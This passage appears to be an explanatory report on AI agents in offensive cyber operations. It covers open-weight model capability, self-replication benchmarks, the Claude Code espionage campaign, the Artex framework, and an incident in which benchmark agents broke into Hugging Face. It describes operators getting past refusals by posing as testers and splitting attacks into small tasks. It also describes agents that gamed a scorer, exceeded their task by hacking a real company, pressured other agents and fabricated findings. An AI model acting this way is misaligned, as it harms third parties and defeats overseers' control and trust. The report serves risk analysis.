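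The estimate comes mainly from GLM-5.2, an open-weight model released in June 2026. It matched Claude Opus 4.6, from February, on AISI's puzzles, but only Claude Opus 4.5, from the previous November, on the cyber ranges. Open-weight models seem further behind on long attacks than on single tasks, although AISI has few ranges and treats them as weaker evidence. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, puts the newer GLM-5.3's lag at the long end of AISI's estimate.

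These models are also cheap to run. A full attempt at a range cost about $85 with either Opus model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. DeepSeek V4-Pro did not get as far as GLM-5.2, but an attacker could run it about 70 times for the price of one Opus attempt.

AISI warns that its estimate doesn't show whether open-weight models will repeat the jumps made by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. If the gap held, an open-weight match for GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI launched in mid-November 2026, would arrive between about March and June 2027. That is a guess based on a gap measured before those jumps.

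The Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 in July 2026. AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested the model shortly before Moonshot was due to publish its weights. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that it completed The Last Ones in 1 of 10 attempts, about three months after Mythos Preview first did so. On average, Kimi K3 reached only step 17 of 32, about level with February's Opus 4.6, while the best American models averaged 28.5.

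Kimi K3 was also well behind the leading models at turning known browser flaws into working attacks. It did not achieve the most serious outcome, running code of the attacker's choice, on any of 41 tasks, whereas the leading models did so on an average of 20. Its one success in ten attempts at The Last Ones is weak evidence about its reliability, since the true success rate could plausibly be below 1% or above 40%. If the rate were 10%, an attacker with initial access to 22 independent targets as weak as The Last Ones would have a 90% chance of at least one success.

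Safeguards are generally a weak barrier, because users can often remove them from open-weight models and AISI has found vulnerabilities in every system it has tested, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*.

### Self-copying and persuasion

An agent that could copy itself to new machines would be harder to shut down. ARC's 2023 agents could not even set up an open-source language model on a rented server. In April 2025, AISI introduced RepliBench, a benchmark for detecting emerging self-copying abilities. AISI reports that success rates on its self-replication tests rose from 5% in 2023 to 60% in 2025. These are simplified tasks, so the figure doesn't mean that an agent has a 60% chance of surviving on the open internet. The 60% figure also predates every model that has completed one of AISI's cyber ranges, and today's agents would probably do better. AISI had seen no evidence of models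 trying to copy themselves spontaneously, which is reassuring about ordinary agents, but a malicious operator can simply tell an agent to do it. An agent running on an open-weight model wouldn't have to steal its own weights, though it would still need to pay for computers to run on or break into them.

ChaosGPT settled on manipulation as its most achievable goal. AISI found that models have become more persuasive, and that over a third of people in the UK have used AI for emotional support or social interaction. But those people chose to use a chatbot, and a malicious agent would have to find its own audience. Even then, persuading people to help with violence is much harder than changing their opinions.

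## What agents have done on real networks

People have used AI agents to break into real organisations since at least 2025. These attacks are a useful check on AISI's tests because real networks have security staff, ordinary users and forgotten machines, which AISI's cyber ranges lacked. But nobody controls the conditions of the attacks, and the public mostly learns about them from companies and governments that choose what to publish.

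### A spying campaign run through Claude Code

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected an espionage campaign that used its coding tool, Claude Code, against about 30 organisations. Anthropic attributes the campaign to a group sponsored by the Chinese state (*Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*, 2025). The targets included large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies.

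Anthropic trains Claude to refuse this kind of work. The operators got round that by claiming to work for legitimate security firms that were testing defences. Their software also split each attack into small technical tasks that each looked harmless on its own.

Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80–90% of the tactical work. People mostly made decisions at a few fixed points.

| Stage | What Claude did | What people did |
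|---|---|---|
| Choosing targets | Very little | Picked the targets and persuaded Claude to help |
| Exploring the network | Listed services and looked for weaknesses | Very little |
| Breaking in | Wrote and tested the attack code, then used it | Approved the attack |
| Moving to other machines | Collected login details and tried them on other systems | Reviewed the login details and approved access to sensitive systems |
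| Taking data | Searched databases, extracted records and sorted them by value | Approved what to take |

In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding a weakness, writing code to exploit it and getting in. A person spent two to ten minutes reviewing the findings and giving approval. At the midpoints of those ranges, the person works 6 minutes for every 150 the agent works, so one operator could in principle run about 25 such attacks at once.

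Anthropic confirmed only "a handful" of successful break-ins. If that means three to five, the group broke into 10% to 17% of its 30 targets, an acceptable rate for a group with that many. There is some evidence that the group then passed its access to other teams for longer operations.

Claude also made things up. It reported login details that didn't work and presented public information as an important discovery, so the operators had to check its claims. Anthropic considers this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. It is probably a bigger obstacle to spying than to breaking in, because an agent can test a password in seconds but has no quick way to tell whether a document is secret.

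Anthropic based the 80–90% figure on the speed, volume and pattern of requests to Claude, and could not see what the group did elsewhere. Any hacking the operators did by hand would lower Claude's share. The percentage is also a poor guide to how much the human work mattered, since people chose the targets and decided whether to go ahead.

Most of the group's hacking tools were standard, free programs for security testing. Its own contribution was the software that connected them to Claude.

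### Artex and the attacks of autumn 2026

A year later, attackers could download that connecting software ready-made, in the form of agentic offensive frameworks. These programs let an AI model run hacking tools by itself, and developers usually write them for authorised security testing. The best known is Artex, which a developer using the name Autumn-27 published on the code-sharing site GitHub in July 2026. A user describes a goal in ordinary language, and Artex's agents turn it into commands and run them. The user connects Artex to a separate model, such as Claude, GPT or DeepSeek.

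The FBI warned about the Artex framework on 13 November, in a notice reprinted in Salina Post's *FBI warning* (2026). Attackers had used Artex since at least August against organisations in finance, government, defence, energy, healthcare and other sectors. In some cases they gained privileged access less than three hours after first targeting an organisation. The FBI said that Artex allowed people with "minimal technical expertise" to run complex attacks on several targets at once.

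In South Korea, attackers used Artex to steal personal information on about 67,000 people from financial institutions. In another attack, hackers went through the backup service of ConnectWise, an IT management company, and tried to sign in to the systems of more than 2,250 customers. The FBI didn't say how many attempts succeeded. Microsoft attributed the ConnectWise attack to Chinese state-backed actors, as Greig reports in *FBI flash alert says Artex tool automating cyberattacks at 'machine speed'* (2026).

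Greig also describes an Amazon investigation that found groups using Artex to steal the credentials that customers use to access AI models. The groups used the stolen credentials to get the computing they needed to search for more. People set up and ran this operation, but it supplied its own computing, as an agent capable of autonomous replication would have to.

DeepSeek's Flash models were the most popular on the attackers' Artex systems that investigators examined. The FBI attributed this to their low cost, their ability, and the lack of any visible safeguards when the user presents an attack as security testing. The spies who used Claude Code had to deceive the model and lost their accounts once Anthropic noticed. Artex users can avoid both problems by picking a different model, though it may be some months behind the best.

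Autumn-27 removed Artex from GitHub on 8 October after reports of abuse, but copies and a commercial version remain available. ThreatRoundup's *FBI* (2026) reports 8,427 Artex control panels visible on the internet between June and late November. About 90% first appeared after the removal. Some belong to researchers and legitimate testers, so this isn't a count of attackers.

The European Commission is the best-known organisation to have reported an attack of this kind. It detected the intrusion on 22 October and confirmed it four weeks later, calling it an "AI-generated cyber campaign". The attack reportedly disrupted personnel systems, including payroll and medical reimbursements, for more than ten days (Martin, 2026, *European Commission confirms cyberattack, says hackers used AI tool*). The Commission had taken several services offline as a precaution, which probably caused some of the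 disruption. Investigators found no evidence of a breach affecting staff broadly, and the Commission knew of no ransom demand.

The Commission did not name the tool, but Politico reported that the EU's cybersecurity service had identified it as Artex. The attacker was still "an unknown individual or group" when Cameron wrote *European Union hit by 'AI-generated' cyber attack* (2026).

On 24 November, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) said it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. Organisations in several sectors had reported incidents involving agentic offensive frameworks. The NCSC named Artex and five other frameworks (Martin, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*, 2026). Faisal reports in *UK Cyber Agency Warns of 'Marked Rise' in AI-Driven Attacks* (2026) that some attacks caused downtime and others gave the attackers a foothold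 for later use.

The attackers exploited only known weaknesses, and the agents used tools that a typical attacker could already get. According to the NCSC, the frameworks work faster than people, search more thoroughly, learn from failures immediately and cost little to run. Their activity is also noisy and therefore easy to detect, although the NCSC warned that future frameworks might be stealthier. The FBI was less reassured, because an attack that takes three hours leaves defenders little time to respond to an alarm.

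A ransomware case called JADEPUFFER fits the same pattern. Ransomware attackers lock up a victim's data and demand payment. The law firm Mishcon de Reya notes that this attack used AI agents but began with an exposed system whose owner had not installed an available fix.

In mid-November, Microsoft's email service, several American banks and the US air traffic system all had serious disruptions within a few days of the FBI's Artex warning. Technical faults explained several of these, and no evidence had linked any of them to Artex when Stanton published *What is ARTEX?* (2026).

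### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, without being told to. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) describe what they found in six days at OpenAI's offices. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, and Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

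OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a hacking benchmark. Each agent had to break into a program through a specified flaw and retrieve a hidden piece of text. The benchmark's creators estimate that 30–40% of the programs can't be broken into that way. Agents with impossible tasks began looking for ways to cheat.

About 1,200 agents were supposed to work separately but sent each other more than 70,000 messages and files in five days. Around 700 of them joined the attack. About 95% of the agents involved ran on an unreleased research model, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

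The agents soon worked out how to produce the hidden text without solving their tasks, but they wrongly believed that an automated scorer would check each run's record to see how they had obtained the text. They targeted Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked so that they could fool it.

- **10 July:** An agent found working Hugging Face login details on the open internet and shared them with the others.
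- **11 July, early morning:** The same agent found that uploading a malicious dataset could make Hugging Face's servers return unrelated data. Hundreds of agents dropped other projects to build on this.
- **11 July, afternoon:** Another agent managed to run its own code on Hugging Face's servers, and the agents began moving through the company's systems.
- **12 July:** Many runs had ended by the morning, including those of the main coordinators, and the attack lost momentum.

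The agents divided the work among themselves. One coordinator sent out hundreds of assignments, and the agents that accepted them often handed parts to others. Of 30 agents the investigators sampled at random, nine had received work that traced back to this coordinator. Some agents acted as recruiters, looking for agents that had almost used up their budgets and pressing them to try experiments that would probably ruin those agents' own tasks but help the group. The agents also developed signals for claiming or stopping work, though these didn't always prevent conflicts. By contrast, GPT-4-delegate struggled in 2023 to delegate even to copies of itself.

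Despite this effort, the agents don't seem to have found anything at Hugging Face that helped them fool the scorer. It is unclear how much of the company's infrastructure they compromised, because that was outside the scope of the investigation.

Wijk and colleagues had too much material to read themselves, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack, to analyse it. They caught the model making mistakes and warn that its summaries may exaggerate how impressive and well coordinated the agents were. The basic sequence of events is probably reliable, because the investigators could check messages against the records of individual runs, but the finer details of how the agents were organised are less certain.

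AISI also had an incident, during a test in which agents had unrestricted internet access. The accountancy body ICAEW writes that AISI credited human review and good security practice with limiting the damage. Martin's *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (2026) reports that models from Google, Anthropic and Meta also reached real systems during security tests in the summer of 2026. Most of the models in these incidents got in by basic means, such as reusing exposed login details.

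These agents weren't malicious, because their operators had only asked them to complete a test. The agents at Hugging Face wrote in their reasoning that the attack was unethical and outside their task, but they joined in anyway, partly because they tended to help other agents. That is worrying for other reasons, but the incident matters here as evidence of ability. If agents can break into a technology company while trying to cheat on a test, an operator who wants a break-in can ask them for one.

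A criminal would still struggle to repeat the operation. OpenAI could afford to run tens of thousands of agents at once, some of them for days, and had switched off GPT-5.6 Sol's filters against hacking requests. Most of the agents used a model unavailable outside the company. A criminal group could more realistically run a few dozen agents on a cheaper model, and nobody has published a comparable test at that scale.

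### What the record leaves out

AI companies can report only the misuse they can see. Anthropic can monitor requests to Claude, but no developer can see how attackers use open-weight models on their own computers, so the published cases probably understate how often attackers use agents. They may also overrepresent clumsy attacks, since a victim who never notices an intrusion can't report it. Companies also have commercial interests. Anthropic, which sells AI, ends its account of the spying campaign by recommending that security teams use AI for defence.

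It can be hard to tell whether an agent was involved. The FBI's *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks* (2026), published on 5 December, lists some signs of one, including fast decisions and quick changes to requests that fail. ("Super Intelligence" is the US government's current term for AI.) Ordinary attack scripts can be fast too. One clue to Artex is the word "artex" in the label a program sends when it contacts a website, but the FBI warns that attackers may change these labels.

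The human share of the work is unknown in most cases. The FBI describes a shift to "largely automated" attacks, but people still choose the targets and supervise the agents, according to ThreatRoundup. The FBI's December notice gives no number of incidents and names no victims. The only estimate of AI's share of the work in these cases is Anthropic's 80–90%, which covers one campaign by a well-resourced group.

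Reports on whether attacks are increasing seem to conflict. Martin reported in September 2026 that software makers were releasing security fixes at record rates, but that attacks had not risen comparably. On 3 November, the NCSC's annual review described a similar situation, as Martin reports in *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (2026). Three weeks later, the agency reported a marked rise in attacks since September.

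Both can be true because the earlier reports compared attacks of every kind with the surge in newly discovered flaws, while the later one covered only attacks that used AI. AI attacks could have doubled or tripled from a low base without changing the total much. Some attackers may also have switched to agents for break-ins they would have attempted anyway. The NCSC didn't publish figures, so we can't say how large the rise was.

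### Who gains more from AI

Dave Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, argued in September that AI helps attackers more than defenders for now. An attacker's agent gets a clear signal when it succeeds, and a failed attempt usually has little consequence. Defenders often can't tell whether an action worked, and they have to act on systems that people are using, where a bad patch or firewall rule can cause the same disruption as an attack. A person therefore has to approve each step, which loses much of the speed that makes agents useful.

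The NCSC's annual review nevertheless said that the "structural advantage will remain with defenders", who own their networks and can monitor and change them. The government has already used leading AI models to look for weaknesses in its own systems, and a pilot project found hundreds of potential problems. The NCSC also said in November that good basic security could prevent nearly everything it had seen.

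These views are compatible. Chismon was comparing how freely each side can use agents, whereas basic security, such as installing patches and removing old login details, works against people and agents alike. Many organisations neglect these basics. That used to be fairly safe if no attacker had time to look for the gaps, but an agent is cheap to run and can search for a long time.

The NCSC's reassurance is also about the attacks it has seen so far, many of which used cheap open models. It may not hold for an attacker with something like GPT-6.2 Astra, which found its own way through Zero Energy. The agency seems to be getting more worried. It titled a December post *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), and considers it "highly likely" that criminals will use AI-powered malware in a ransomware attack on Britain's critical infrastructure by 2028.

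The attackers in these cases mainly wanted money, secrets and access to more systems. The NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) judges that AI is unlikely to fundamentally change what hostile groups want, and highly likely to make them faster and more efficient. None of these reports describes anyone releasing an agent with an open-ended destructive goal since ChaosGPT. There may well have been some, but an agent that achieved as little as ChaosGPT did would be unlikely to appear in an FBI warning.
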